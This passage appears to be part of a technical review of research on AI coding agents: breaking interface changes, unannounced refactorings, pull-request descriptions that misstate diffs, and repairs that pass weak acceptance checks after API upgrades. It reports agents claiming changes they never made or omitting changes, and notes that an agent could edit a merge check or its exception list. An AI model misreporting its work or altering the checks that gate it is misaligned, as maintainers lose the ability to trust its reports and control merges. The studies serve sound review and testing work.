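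Both studies judged each refactored file on its own. The new parameter in `total`, for example, could be part of a sensible refactoring that also updates the call in `Checkout.java`. A model that returns only `Invoice.java` cannot make that update, so the October study would count the change as a broken caller. A coding agent with access to the whole project could edit both files, and the compiler would list any call the agent missed.

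Agents often make the right change in one place but don't update the code that depends on it. *RefactorPlatform* (2026) examines failed attempts at refactoring whole projects, and this mistake accounted for 50.9% of the failures on RefactorBench, a set of Python tasks.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) describes the same pattern in larger tasks. When the reference solution changed up to about five files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed a similar number. When it changed more, they changed fewer files than it did. They had often edited the central files but stopped before reaching less prominent callers, configuration files and test data. In some attempts, they used up their turns repeatedly reading files, making edits, seeing tests fail and undoing the edits.

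Refactorings that combine several steps are especially difficult. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex access to entire Java projects and asked for 200 refactorings. It completed 138 of the 167 that involved a single step, such as moving a method to another class, but only 13 of the 33 that combined two, such as moving a method and renaming it. In most of the failures, the model left the refactoring incomplete or did a different one from the one requested, so the code may still have worked.

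Development environments such as IntelliJ IDEA have long offered a more reliable way to rename a method. They update every reference they can resolve in the project, without anyone retyping the code. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Rename Refactoring* (2026), language models identify which names belong to the same change, and the development environment carries out each rename. The clipboard tool from sketch.dev divides the work in the same way.

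In one example, a developer was replacing the term "Join" with "Query". The system inferred a general rule from the first rename, applied it to the rest of the file and then found seven other files that needed the same change. When it reached a public method, `getAllJoinHints`, it narrowed the rule to exclude public-facing methods. A development environment can update callers only in the project it has open, so renaming that method could still have broken code in other projects.

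## Breaking and undeclared changes in coding agents' pull requests

In the Java experiments, researchers chose the files and wrote the prompts, but pull requests in public projects come from ordinary work, where a coding agent can open any file, update the callers and describe its changes to the project's maintainers. The *AIDev* dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had opened on GitHub by 1 August 2025. It also includes the code changes for the 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity).

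Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched the Python projects in this collection for changes that could break callers. They found such changes in 3.45% of the agents' patches and 7.40% of the human ones, but the agents had the higher rate in refactoring and routine maintenance.

### Finding a broken signature in a diff

Ferdous and colleagues started with 7,191 pull requests by agents and 1,402 by people. They kept only features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactorings and chores (routine upkeep), which left 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by people. They then removed tests, examples and other peripheral files, which left 60,324 patches, each recording what one commit changed in one Python file.

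Most API comparison tools need two complete versions of a program, but a patch contains only fragments of it, called hunks. A hunk shows the changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. The researchers therefore wrote a detector that works on hunks. Suppose an agent renames the `gap` parameter of `due_dates`:

```diff
-def due_dates(start: int, count: int, gap: int = 7, *, skip=()) -> list[int]:
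+def due_dates(start: int, count: int, interval: int = 7, *, skip=()) -> list[int]:
     """Days on which payments fall due, leaving out any day in skip."""
-    days = [start + gap * i for i in range(count)]
+    days = [start + interval * i for i in range(count)]
     return [d for d in days if d not in skip]
```

The detector rebuilds the old code from the unmarked lines and those with a minus sign, and the new code from the unmarked lines and those with a plus sign. Python's own parser then turns each version into a syntax tree, which stores the parts of a function separately:

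| Part of the function | Old tree | New tree |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `due_dates` | `due_dates` |
| Ordinary parameters | `start`, `count`, `gap` | `start`, `count`, `interval` |
| Keyword-only parameters | `skip` | `skip` |
| Return type | `list[int]` | `list[int]` |

Finally, the detector compares the trees using 17 patterns of removal, modification and addition from AexPy, an API comparison tool for Python. Here `gap` has disappeared from the parameters, so the patch contains a potential breaking change. The edit to the line that calculates `days` doesn't count because it is inside the function. If the agent had renamed only the local variable `days`, the two columns would be identical and the detector would report nothing.

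The detector raises some false alarms because it works from fragments. Ferdous and colleagues acknowledge that it can flag a function defined inside another function, although no other file can call that function. A function that moves to a new file may appear to have been removed, even if the old file imports it so that existing calls still work. The detector also treats each commit separately. If an agent renames a parameter in its first commit and restores the name in its third, the detector counts two potential breaking changes, although the finished pull request breaks nothing.

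### Agents and people compared

The table shows the share of patches with at least one potential breaking change.

| Type of pull request | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

The agents' overall rates ranged from 2.62% for OpenAI Codex to 5.10% for Claude Code. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people when they write new code and riskier when they maintain old code. They count performance work as new code, although the agents did worse than people on it. The human figure for performance work is very uncertain, because it probably comes from fewer than 20 pull requests. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports that only 1.3% of the human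 pull requests in the dataset are labelled as performance work.

The overall human rate of 7.40% depends almost entirely on feature pull requests. No other type exceeds 5.32%, so at least 86% of the human patches must belong to feature pull requests, although these were only 29% of the human pull requests. If all five types counted equally, the agents would have the higher average, at 5.2% compared with 4.7% for humans.

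The human pull requests were also much larger, averaging about 36 patches each compared with 5 for the agents. About 21% of the human pull requests contained a potential breaking change, compared with 11% of the agents'. The 2,733 human patches with such a change came from fewer than 300 pull requests, an average of at least nine each. A small number of very large pull requests could therefore account for much of the difference between agents and people.

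Some of those patches may not be the work of the person who opened the pull request. When developers update their branch with the rest of the project's changes, Git often records a merge commit, whose diff can contain everything other people changed in the meantime. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, describe an earlier study in which they retrieved code changes for pull requests from the same dataset. They discarded 10,166 of 15,284 records because those records came from merge commits. Ferdous and colleagues don't mention removing merge commits.

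The labels "agent" and "human" are uncertain as well. The dataset identifies most Claude Code pull requests by a line that names Claude as a co-author, but a person who wrote part of the code might also include that line. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found bots among the supposedly human accounts and removed 1,044 pull requests. The human pull requests also come from projects with at least 500 stars, while the agents' come from projects with at least 100. More popular projects may have larger interfaces, and so more that a change could break.

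Agents and people also did different kinds of work. Chores made up 12.8% of the human pull requests but only 1.8% of Copilot's and 2.6% of Codex's. Maintainers may give agents a particular kind of chore, such as replacing outdated code throughout a project, that changes more signatures than the chores people do themselves. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigned the types of work from each pull request's title and description. Peng and colleagues checked a small sample of 28 pull requests and found that the dataset's labels identified only 53% of those that a person considered performance work.

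### What counts as a break

Two researchers checked 94 of the 3,538 patches the detector flagged. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the detector is usually right when it reports an interface change. But nobody checked the 56,786 patches where it found nothing, so its recall (the share of all potential breaking changes it finds) is unknown. If it missed a change in one in 50 of those patches in each group, the agents' rate would rise to 5.4% and the human rate to 9.2%. The gap would change if the detector missed more in one group than in the other.

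Many of the changes were probably intentional. Renaming a public method on request changes its signature, and a chore might remove a function that the project deprecated years ago. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents' commits to Java projects. In commits whose messages described them as refactoring, 52.4% of the refactorings changed only the signatures of classes, methods or fields, for example by renaming a method or adding a parameter. The figure for human refactoring was 54.9%. The rate of potential breaking changes in refactoring may therefore be high because of what people ask for, but this doesn't explain why it was higher for agents than for humans.

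Ferdous and colleagues count every changed signature, even if nothing calls the function. This makes sense for a library, whose callers are mostly in other people's projects, but it exaggerates the danger in an application whose code only its own developers use. In the Java experiments, the search for callers found far fewer broken callers than changed signatures.

The study is best read as measuring how often patches alter an interface. It gives some reason to review agents' refactorings and chores carefully, but no reason to trust the features agents write more than those people write. All the agents' pull requests date from before August 2025, so the rates may not apply to the agents programmers use now.

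### Whose confidence?

Ferdous and colleagues also describe a "Confidence Trap", in which agents introduce breaking changes even when they are highly confident. Potential breaking changes appeared in 3.94% of patches with a confidence score of 8 out of 10, 3.96% of those with a score of 9, and 3.16% of those with a score of 10. The researchers conclude that an agent's confidence does not reliably indicate whether its code is safe.

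The scores probably record GPT-4.1-mini's confidence in its classification of each pull request's purpose, not the agents' confidence in their code. In their description of the dataset, Li and colleagues list only one table of annotations, which contains these classifications, and mention no score that an agent gave its own code. It would also be surprising if five competing products all rated their work on the same scale. A 10 would then mean high confidence that a pull request was, say, a bug fix. There is no reason to expect that to predict a broken signature, so the result is not evidence about whether agents can identify their own risky code.

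### Making an API comparison block a merge

A project's maintainers can find broken signatures by comparing the complete old and new versions of its code, instead of estimating how often agents break them. Griffe, AexPy and pidiff do this for Python. For Java, japicmp and Revapi compare compiled libraries, so they also catch changes that break callers that haven't been recompiled. For Rust, cargo-semver-checks normally compares a library with its last published release.

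Griffe needs only one command to compare the current `schedule` module with the version on the project's main branch:

```text
griffe check schedule --against main
```

If the command finds a breaking change, it exits with an error code, but this doesn't block a merge by itself. To make the command an acceptance check, the project has its automated build service run it on every pull request, and a maintainer marks the check as required in the settings for the main branch. GitHub then blocks each pull request from being merged until the check passes, whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

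The project also needs a way to allow intentional breaks. Many projects use semantic versioning, in which a release that breaks compatibility increases the first part of the version number, for example from 2.4.1 to 3.0.0, and compatible releases change only the later parts. Cargo-semver-checks accepts an incompatible change if the first number has increased. Chen and colleagues report that maintainers frequently don't follow the convention, so it helps to check automatically whether the new version number fits the changes. Other projects keep a list of approved exceptions.

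An agent that can edit the whole project may be able to edit the exception list or the file that starts the check. On GitHub, a pull request can change the file that starts the check, and the check can then run from the changed version. The project should therefore require a named person to approve any change to either file. GitHub supports this requirement.

Automatic checks matter more when pull requests get little human attention. Li and colleagues found that 58% of the agents' pull requests and 75% of the human ones had no recorded review in the first version of the dataset, from June 2025, though reviewers may have discussed some of them elsewhere. Half of the accepted Codex pull requests closed within 18 minutes, and few people could find every caller of a changed function in that time.

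Chen and colleagues reviewed 43 methods for detecting breaking changes. They found that the methods detected syntactic changes accurately but covered only some behavioural changes, so a project that requires an API comparison still needs tests.

### Refactoring in commits about something else

Developers often clean up untidy code in the same commit as a bug fix, and agents do too. Horikawa and colleagues used a program called RefactoringMiner to find 51,412 refactorings, such as renamed variables and extracted methods, in 14,998 commits by agents. Of these refactorings, 18,801 (36.6%) were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring.

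That figure comes from the revised version of the study. An earlier version found that 54% of 15,451 refactorings were in such commits, and Ferdous and colleagues still cite "over 53%". The new figure is based on more than three times as many refactorings.

Commits that mentioned refactoring contained about eight refactorings each, and the other commits contained fewer than two. So the unannounced refactorings were mostly small additions to other work, such as a renamed variable in a bug fix. A reviewer still has to check that each one preserves behaviour, which is harder when the same diff is supposed to change some behaviour.

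Not all 18,801 were undeclared changes. An agent may have left a refactoring out of the commit message but mentioned it in the pull-request description. But the study identified stated refactoring by searching for keywords, some as broad as words beginning with "Fix" or "Add", so a message such as "Add login page" could count as announcing a refactoring that it never mentions. These problems affect the figure in opposite directions, so the true share could be higher or lower.

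Agents may not be worse than people in this respect. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) compared agents' and developers' patches for reported issues and found that developers mixed in refactoring more often. This fits the evidence from the bug-fixing experiments that agents tend to keep code that developers would remove. Neither study shows whether developers described their extra edits more fully than agents did.

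Horikawa and colleagues recommend telling agents, in the instruction files that many of them read before starting work, to avoid refactoring outside the task. They also suggest putting any tidying in separate commits or pull requests. Reviewers could then treat any behavioural change in a commit meant only to tidy code as a mistake, even if the agent described its changes poorly.

### Do the descriptions match the code?

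Reviewers usually read an agent's description before its diff, so an omission or false claim in the description can affect what they look for. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%). The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for the other three agents.

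They calculated a score from 0 to 1 for each pull request:

*s* = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The second checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, have changed. The third checks whether the description's wording suits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch.

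This formula can detect false claims better than omissions. Suppose a description says the agent added tests, but no test file changed. If the file-type part is 0 and the other two are perfect, the total is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, just below the threshold. If the description is instead far too short for the amount of changed code, the scope part might be 0, but the total would still be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is above the threshold. An omission therefore counts as a serious mismatch only if the description also loses marks on another part.

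Gong and colleagues also labelled 600 pull requests by hand to test the score. The score flagged 55% of the clearly misleading descriptions, and 74% of the descriptions it flagged were in fact clearly misleading. If these percentages held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of pull requests would have clearly misleading descriptions. This figure would exclude partly accurate descriptions, which the researchers counted as accurate for this test.

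They classified 432 partly or clearly inaccurate descriptions by type of mismatch. In 45.4%, the agent claimed a change that wasn't in the code; 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or generic text. Omissions were the most common problem in refactoring, at 40.5%. Ferdous and colleagues found that refactoring was also where agents changed interfaces more often than people did.

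Many of the false claims may come from unfinished work. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 serious mismatches, and 74% of its inaccurate descriptions claimed changes that the pull requests did not contain. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents opened a pull request with a plan and never carried it out. An empty diff is much easier to notice than an extra edit among hundreds of correct lines.

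Two other studies compared agents with people by measuring how closely their descriptions matched the code changes in meaning. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's (0.72 vs 0.68 similarity), but their pull-request descriptions matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 vs 0.88). Agents thus seem to describe single steps well but summarise whole pull requests a little less accurately. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit their diffs.

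Such averages are a poor measure of undeclared changes. A description of 200 changed lines can be almost perfect and still omit the one that changes a default value. The model that wrote the Linux patch described nearly everything it had done, omitting only the missing marker.

### Checking a description against the diff

A more exact check compares individual changes with individual claims in the pull request's description. Ordinary software can list facts about the diff, including which files changed, which functions appeared or disappeared, and which parameters or defaults differ. A reviewer or a second model then looks for each fact in the description, and any that is missing is an undeclared change. Checking each claim against the diff also finds claims with no matching edit.

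Suppose an agent describes a change to `schedule.py` as "Add an optional `last` parameter to `due_dates`, with a test." The comparison might produce this:

| Change or claim | In the diff | In the description |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter `last`, default `None` | yes | yes |
| Default of `gap` changed from 7 to 30 | yes | no |
| New test | no | yes |

The second row is an undeclared change that would alter the dates in `billing.py`. The third row is a false claim, which could lower Gong and colleagues' score enough to flag the pull request. If the agent corrected the description by deleting "with a test", the score might rise to 1, but the changed default would still be undeclared.

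The list of changes should come from the code, without help from the model that made the edit. A model that dropped a line by mistake may still not mention it when asked for a fuller description. Software that compares syntax trees will list a changed default even if the model missed it.

Changes inside a function are harder to list. Comparing syntax trees shows that a condition changed from `<` to `<=`, but someone still has to decide whether the description "fix the date calculation" covers it. In a large pull request, a list of every changed expression would overwhelm the reviewer. A practical compromise is to require the description to mention every interface change, every deleted test and every changed file outside the target region, and to leave the rest to normal review.

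Pull request descriptions also contain claims that a diff can't confirm, such as that the new code is faster. Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people, up to June 2026. Agents reported some form of validation in 82% of theirs and people in 81%. Among the pull requests that reported validation, agents relied on benchmarks in 46% and people in 57%, while agents more often argued from the code alone. Only about half of these pull requests in either group gave a performance measurement. The researchers accepted claims of testing as written and warn that a model's claim may be wrong. A project can avoid depending on such claims if its own build service runs the tests and benchmarks and attaches the results.

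### What maintainers accept

Maintainers merged 28% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged for seriously mismatched descriptions and 80% of the others. Most of the flagged pull requests, 234, came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only 8 of them. Many of Copilot's may have contained little or no code to merge, so the lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers notice misleading descriptions.

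Cursor's figures are more relevant to undeclared changes because about half of its inaccurate descriptions left something out. Maintainers merged 68% of its flagged pull requests and 73% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence, since only 31 pull requests were flagged, but it is consistent with reviewers accepting undeclared changes.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. This standard is broader than passing tests, because a maintainer can reject working code that breaks the interface or changes too much.

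## Repairs that run without error and return wrong results after an API change

A model can break callers by changing the function they use. Callers can also break without any edit to the project, when a new version of the language or a library behaves differently. If a programmer asks a model to repair the code after such an upgrade, the repaired code must behave on the new version as the original did on the old one.

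*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well acceptance checks catch repairs that run normally but return wrong results. Checks that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the possible wrong repairs. Adding a single input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5%, but it helped much less with the few wrong programs that the study's strongest model wrote.

### Changes that raise no error

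If an upgrade removes a function, the first call to it fails with an error that gives the line. Other changes are quiet, because every call still succeeds but some results differ. Here is one in Python:

```python
from enum import IntEnum

class Priority(IntEnum):
    LOW = 1
    HIGH = 3

print(str(Priority.HIGH))
```

Calling `str()` on the same enum member returns `Priority.HIGH` in Python 3.10 and `3` in Python 3.11. The release-note text in Python's *Copyedit, xref and organize enum section* sensibly explains that the change makes `str()` give the same output as `format()`. But a program that saves these labels to a file would start writing labels that don't match the ones already there.

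According to *What's New In Python 3.12*, `sum()` now uses Neumaier summation to add floats (numbers with a decimal point) more accurately. A float holds only about 16 significant digits, so adding floats often drops a small remainder. The old `sum()` added from left to right and lost each remainder. Neumaier's method collects the remainders in a separate total and adds them back at the end.

A post on Python's forum, *How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?*, gives the example of adding the floats 2⁵³, 1 and 1. Neighbouring floats of that size are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ rounds back to 2⁵³. Left-to-right addition therefore loses both ones and gives 9007199254740992, while the new `sum()` gives the correct 9007199254740994.

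Most programs benefit from the extra accuracy. One exception is a program that compares its sums with ledger totals stored by an older version, because some of the sums will no longer match. Chen and colleagues also mention that the default value of a Node.js setting, `Buffer.poolSize`, increased eightfold, which silently changed how a program divided its uploads into chunks.

### One repair worked through

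One task in the study concerns the new `sum()`. The researchers keep the hidden inputs private so that nobody can train a model on them, so the code below is only an illustration. Suppose a ledger program must return exactly the totals it returned on Python 3.9:

```python
def ledger_total(amounts):
    return sum(amounts)
```

A model that reads about improved accuracy in the release notes might conclude that accuracy is the goal and switch to Python's most accurate summation function:

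```python
def ledger_total(amounts):
    return math.fsum(amounts)
```

This is wrong, because the program has to reproduce the old rounding errors. The correct repair adds the amounts one at a time:

```python
def ledger_total(amounts):
    total = 0
    for amount in amounts:
        total += amount
    return total
```

A typical test might use the amounts 12.5, 3.25 and 8. A computer can store all three exactly, so nothing is lost to rounding and every version returns 23.75. An edge input is chosen to exercise the documented change. A good example, from the Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, is ten amounts of 0.1, which add up to exactly 1 with the new `sum()` but not when added one by one.

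| Version | 12.5, 3.25, 8 | Ten amounts of 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original on Python 3.9 | 23.75 | 0.9999999999999999 | 0.6 |
| Original on Python 3.12 | 23.75 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| `math.fsum` | 23.75 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sort the amounts, then add one by one | 23.75 | 0.9999999999999999 | 0.6000000000000001 |
| Add one by one | 23.75 | 0.9999999999999999 | 0.6 |

The edge input in the third column exposes the unrepaired program and the `math.fsum` version, but not the version that sorts the amounts first, because sorting makes no difference when the amounts are all equal. The input in the last column exposes only the sorting version.

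In the study's own `sum()` task, the unrepaired program also passes on typical inputs but fails on the edge input. Only one of the six available versions is correct.

### How the study compared acceptance checks

Chen and colleagues wrote 73 tasks based on documented changes in CPython (the standard version of Python), Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and the SQLite database. In 25 tasks the change alters behaviour without causing an error, and in 34 it causes an error. Another 7 have no correct repair among the options, so the right decision is to release nothing. The last 7 are controls that the upgrade doesn't affect.

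In the main experiment, each program was a template, and the models filled its gaps by choosing from a menu of short code fragments. The ledger program's menu might offer `sum(amounts)`, `math.fsum(amounts)` and a loop. This is less realistic than having the models write code freely, but it let the researchers run every possible repair and identify the wrong ones.

Each task had a hidden contract with inputs that the models never saw. A repair counted as correct if it met the stated requirement on all of those inputs, matched the old program's output wherever the requirement applied, and left the same files behind.

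An acceptance check used only the visible inputs, and it could accept a wrong repair (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong repairs that pass. If a menu includes five wrong repairs and two of them pass, the rate is 40%, even if a model always picks the correct repair.

The checks applied the same rules and differed only in their inputs. For each added input, the researchers ran the old program on the old version to get the expected output instead of working it out by hand.

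### The effect of one extra input

The table covers every possible repair in 52 affected tasks that the researchers had set aside for testing. GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost member of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, wrote the extra inputs. It was given the requirement, the release note and a typical example, but not the program, the possible repairs or the hidden inputs.

| Inputs used by the check | Wrong repairs accepted | Correct repairs rejected |
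|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Plus one edge input by the researchers | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Plus one input by the separate model | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| Plus up to three inputs by the separate model | 7.0% | 1.0% |

With typical inputs, the unrepaired program passed in 18 of the 52 tasks, so a model could have passed the check in those tasks by changing nothing. Repairs were harder to check for quiet API changes, which cause no error, than for changes that do. The edge input cut false acceptances from 57% to 8% for quiet changes and from 30% to 5% for changes that cause errors. The false acceptances in the second group show that a repair can remove the error and still return a wrong result.

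An even weaker check confirms only that the program finishes normally and that its output has the right form. In the same team's earlier study of 33 tasks, this check accepted 80% of wrong repairs.

One well-chosen input can expose a wrong result because the release note identifies what changed. The fuzzing experiments on refactored Python functions needed up to 2,000 inputs per function because nothing indicated where the two versions might differ.

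Chen and colleagues also tried to guard against bad inputs by asking GPT-5.6-luna whether the old output for each one was still required. One version of the check dropped every input that the model answered "no" for. This raised the false acceptance rate from 7.0% to 15.7% and prevented no false rejections. The model had often rejected the most useful inputs. In the ledger example, 0.9999999999999999 is easy to dismiss as an old inaccuracy that the upgrade fixed, but the contract requires it.

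Repair tools for dependency upgrades usually rely on the project's existing tests. *DepRepair* (2026) gives a model the relevant release notes and the affected calls, and counts a repair as successful if the project's tests pass. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) runs a failing test under the old and new library versions and looks for calls whose return values differ, which helps the model find the cause. It raised the average pass rate by up to 17% over an ordinary agent. But if the existing tests use only typical inputs, they can accept the same wrong repairs as the checks in this study.

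### Wrong repairs that pass the edge input

The 41% figure depends on which wrong repairs the researchers included. When they expanded the set from 405 fragments to 1,491, the rate for typical inputs fell to 27.8%, because most of the new fragments failed in obvious ways. The number of wrong programs that went undetected still rose, from 113 to 445 with typical inputs and from 14 to 46 with the edge input.

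Chen and colleagues then added 233 fragments that gave the right output on typical inputs. In the test tasks, this produced 297 wrong programs that were especially hard to detect. Of these, 31 passed the edge input and 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, but only 10 passed both. An edge input tests only one point in the range of affected inputs, so a program can handle that point correctly and fail elsewhere, as the sorting version does. Eighteen of the 31 passed for this reason, and GPT-5.6-luna's inputs caught all 18. Of the 10 programs that passed both, 8 had a limit that was slightly off or a condition that covered too many cases. For these, Chen and colleagues suggest testing values around the documented limit.

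### When models write the whole program

In a further experiment, three models wrote complete replacement programs instead of choosing fragments. Each model attempted all 52 tasks four times, making 208 attempts per model. The table includes only programs that ran normally on the typical input, and the percentages are averages over the documented changes.

| Model | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Wrong ones accepted, typical inputs | Wrong ones accepted, with edge input |
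|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 109 | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 176 | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna wrote the fewest wrong programs, but the edge input missed nearly half of them. This is probably because a stronger model already handles the case in the release note correctly, so its remaining mistakes are in less obvious cases that an input based on the note is unlikely to reach.

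A check that works well on a weaker model's repairs may therefore catch a much smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. With the edge input, about 5.8% of all GPT-5.6-luna's attempts were wrong programs that passed, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The figure for gpt-oss-20b is lower partly because it returned no usable program in 62 attempts. GPT-5.6-luna was still more useful, since it wrote almost twice as many correct programs.

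The evidence on GPT-5.6-luna is limited because its 23 wrong programs concern only nine documented changes, and the fall from 71.3% to 48.1% was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues didn't test any of the more expensive models as repairers, so we don't know how many of those models' mistakes an edge input would reveal.

### A model's own tests

Coding agents often write tests for their own work. To see how much this helps, the researchers asked each model in the menu experiment to write test inputs before it repaired a program. The old program again supplied the expected outputs. The table shows how many wrong repairs passed these tests in 456 attempts per model.

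| Model | Typical inputs | Plus its own tests | Plus the edge input | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 | 8 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 49 | 30 | 7 | 8 |

The edge input helped more than the model's own tests in all four cases and did not reduce the number of correct repairs. The improvement from the edge input was statistically significant for the three open-weight models, while no improvement from the models' own tests was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

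The weaker models often failed to write usable tests. Qwen3-8B wrote at least one for only 30 of the 73 tasks, compared with 71 for GPT-5.6-luna.

The study offers little evidence that a model that misreads a release note repeats the mistake in its tests. On the 21 tasks for which all the models had written tests, a model's own tests missed 16.1% of its wrong repairs on average, and tests by a different model missed 18.7%. GPT-5.6-luna's tests were the best or joint best for every model's repairs. The numbers are small, but they suggest that it matters more whether the test writer is capable than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the repair.

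Models were less reliable when they also had to predict the expected outputs. In the whole-program experiment, each model supplied up to five tests with its program. These tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's, because the models had predicted the wrong outputs. The tests also missed errors. Of GPT-5.6-luna's 23 wrong programs, 15 passed both the typical inputs and the model's own tests, and the edge input caught only 4 of those 15.

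When the old version is still available, it is safer to let a model suggest inputs and have the old program produce the expected outputs. This works only for behaviour that the upgrade was supposed to leave unchanged, so somebody has to decide which behaviour that is.

### Who decides what is correct?

The researchers wrote the programs, menus, edge inputs and hidden contracts, so their edge inputs may be unusually similar to the hidden ones. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs are less open to this concern because it never saw the hidden inputs. Three of its 176 inputs happened to match a hidden one, and excluding those three raises the false acceptance rate from 7.0% to 9.0%.

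That result may not apply to other models. Two smaller models wrote inputs for the hardest menu. Qwen3-8B's inputs failed to catch 18.2% of the wrong repairs. Those from qwen3.6 missed 9.4% but rejected 8.3% of the correct ones.

GPT-5.6-luna audited all 73 contracts and flagged 34, most often because a check seemed stricter than the written requirement. Three people, including the study's first author, then reviewed 40 of the contracts for excessive strictness. None of them agreed with any of the 11 strictness flags in that sample, though two considered one other contract too strict. Removing the most disputed checks did not change any verdict.

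The audit's objections to the classification of three tasks remain unresolved. For two Node.js tasks, the quoted documentation describes the history of a function's deprecation instead of its removal. Some of the "no correct repair" labels also depend on how much of the old behaviour the contract requires a repair to preserve. In the team's earlier work, four such tasks each gained two to five correct repairs when the contract kept only the stated requirement and no longer required the old output.

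The evidence isn't strong by the standard Chen and colleagues set in advance. Too many contracts drew objections in the audit, and the check that relied on GPT-5.6-luna's labels missed its target. But the edge input's effect still appeared in all three runtimes and on 15 changes that the researchers added after first observing it.

### Can agents find bugs that nobody mentions?

An upgrade comes with release notes that describe possible problems, but in most programming tasks an agent has to work out for itself what its change might break. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, tested whether agents can do this, using 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first pull request completed a task but introduced a defect, and the second fixed it, typically about three months later.

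The agent received only the first task. The researchers then tested its code for both the requested change and the later defect. On average, the 11 models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but did so without the defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, at 24.5%.

Agents could usually fix these defects once they knew about them, but they often didn't notice them on their own. Given a description of the defect, five of the models fixed it in 91.2% of cases. Without that description, the same five completed the original task and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases.

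Agents had more trouble avoiding defects that produced a wrong result (12.5% success) than those that raised an error (18.5%). In one task, they had to change the order of two steps in a Python library. Users often supplied a function that returned a generator, and in the new order the library read the generator twice, the same problem as in the rewritten `due_dates`. All 11 models missed this, although the repair took only one line.

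Patel and colleagues tried two remedies with three of the models. In one, they prompted the agent to look for unstated edge cases. In the other, the agent ran the coding tool's own review command on its finished work. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of tasks completed and the second is the percentage completed without the later defect.

| Model | No extra step | Edge-case prompt | Self-review | Both |
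|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 / 18.4 | 82.5 / 31.6 | 69.8 / 24.1 | 70.3 / 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8 / 24.5 | 75.5 / 32.5 | 68.4 / 35.8 | 64.6 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9 / 17.0 | 44.8 / 13.7 | 57.1 / 18.4 | 42.5 / 14.2 |

Self-review helped all three models avoid the later defect, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that review brought no improvement. Self-review also made every model fail more of the original tasks. The edge-case prompt worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which avoided many more defects and completed only slightly fewer tasks. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided fewer defects and completed fewer tasks.

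Looking for more problems can introduce new ones, as a task from the networking library aiohttp shows. The original developer's fix for a fault in the handling of cancelled requests no longer clearly distinguished closing a connection from releasing it for reuse. Without extra instructions, Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake. With the edge-case prompt, it avoided the mistake but also tidied up other code, and the tests for the original task failed. Running those tests again after a review would catch such failures.

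The benchmark covers only defects that human developers introduced and later found, so an agent could make a different mistake without losing marks. It also doesn't penalise unnecessary safety checks, so an agent could score well by adding the sort of defensive code that enlarged many of the one-line bug fixes in the over-editing experiments.

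## Regressions that accumulate over repeated edits: SWE-CI and related tests

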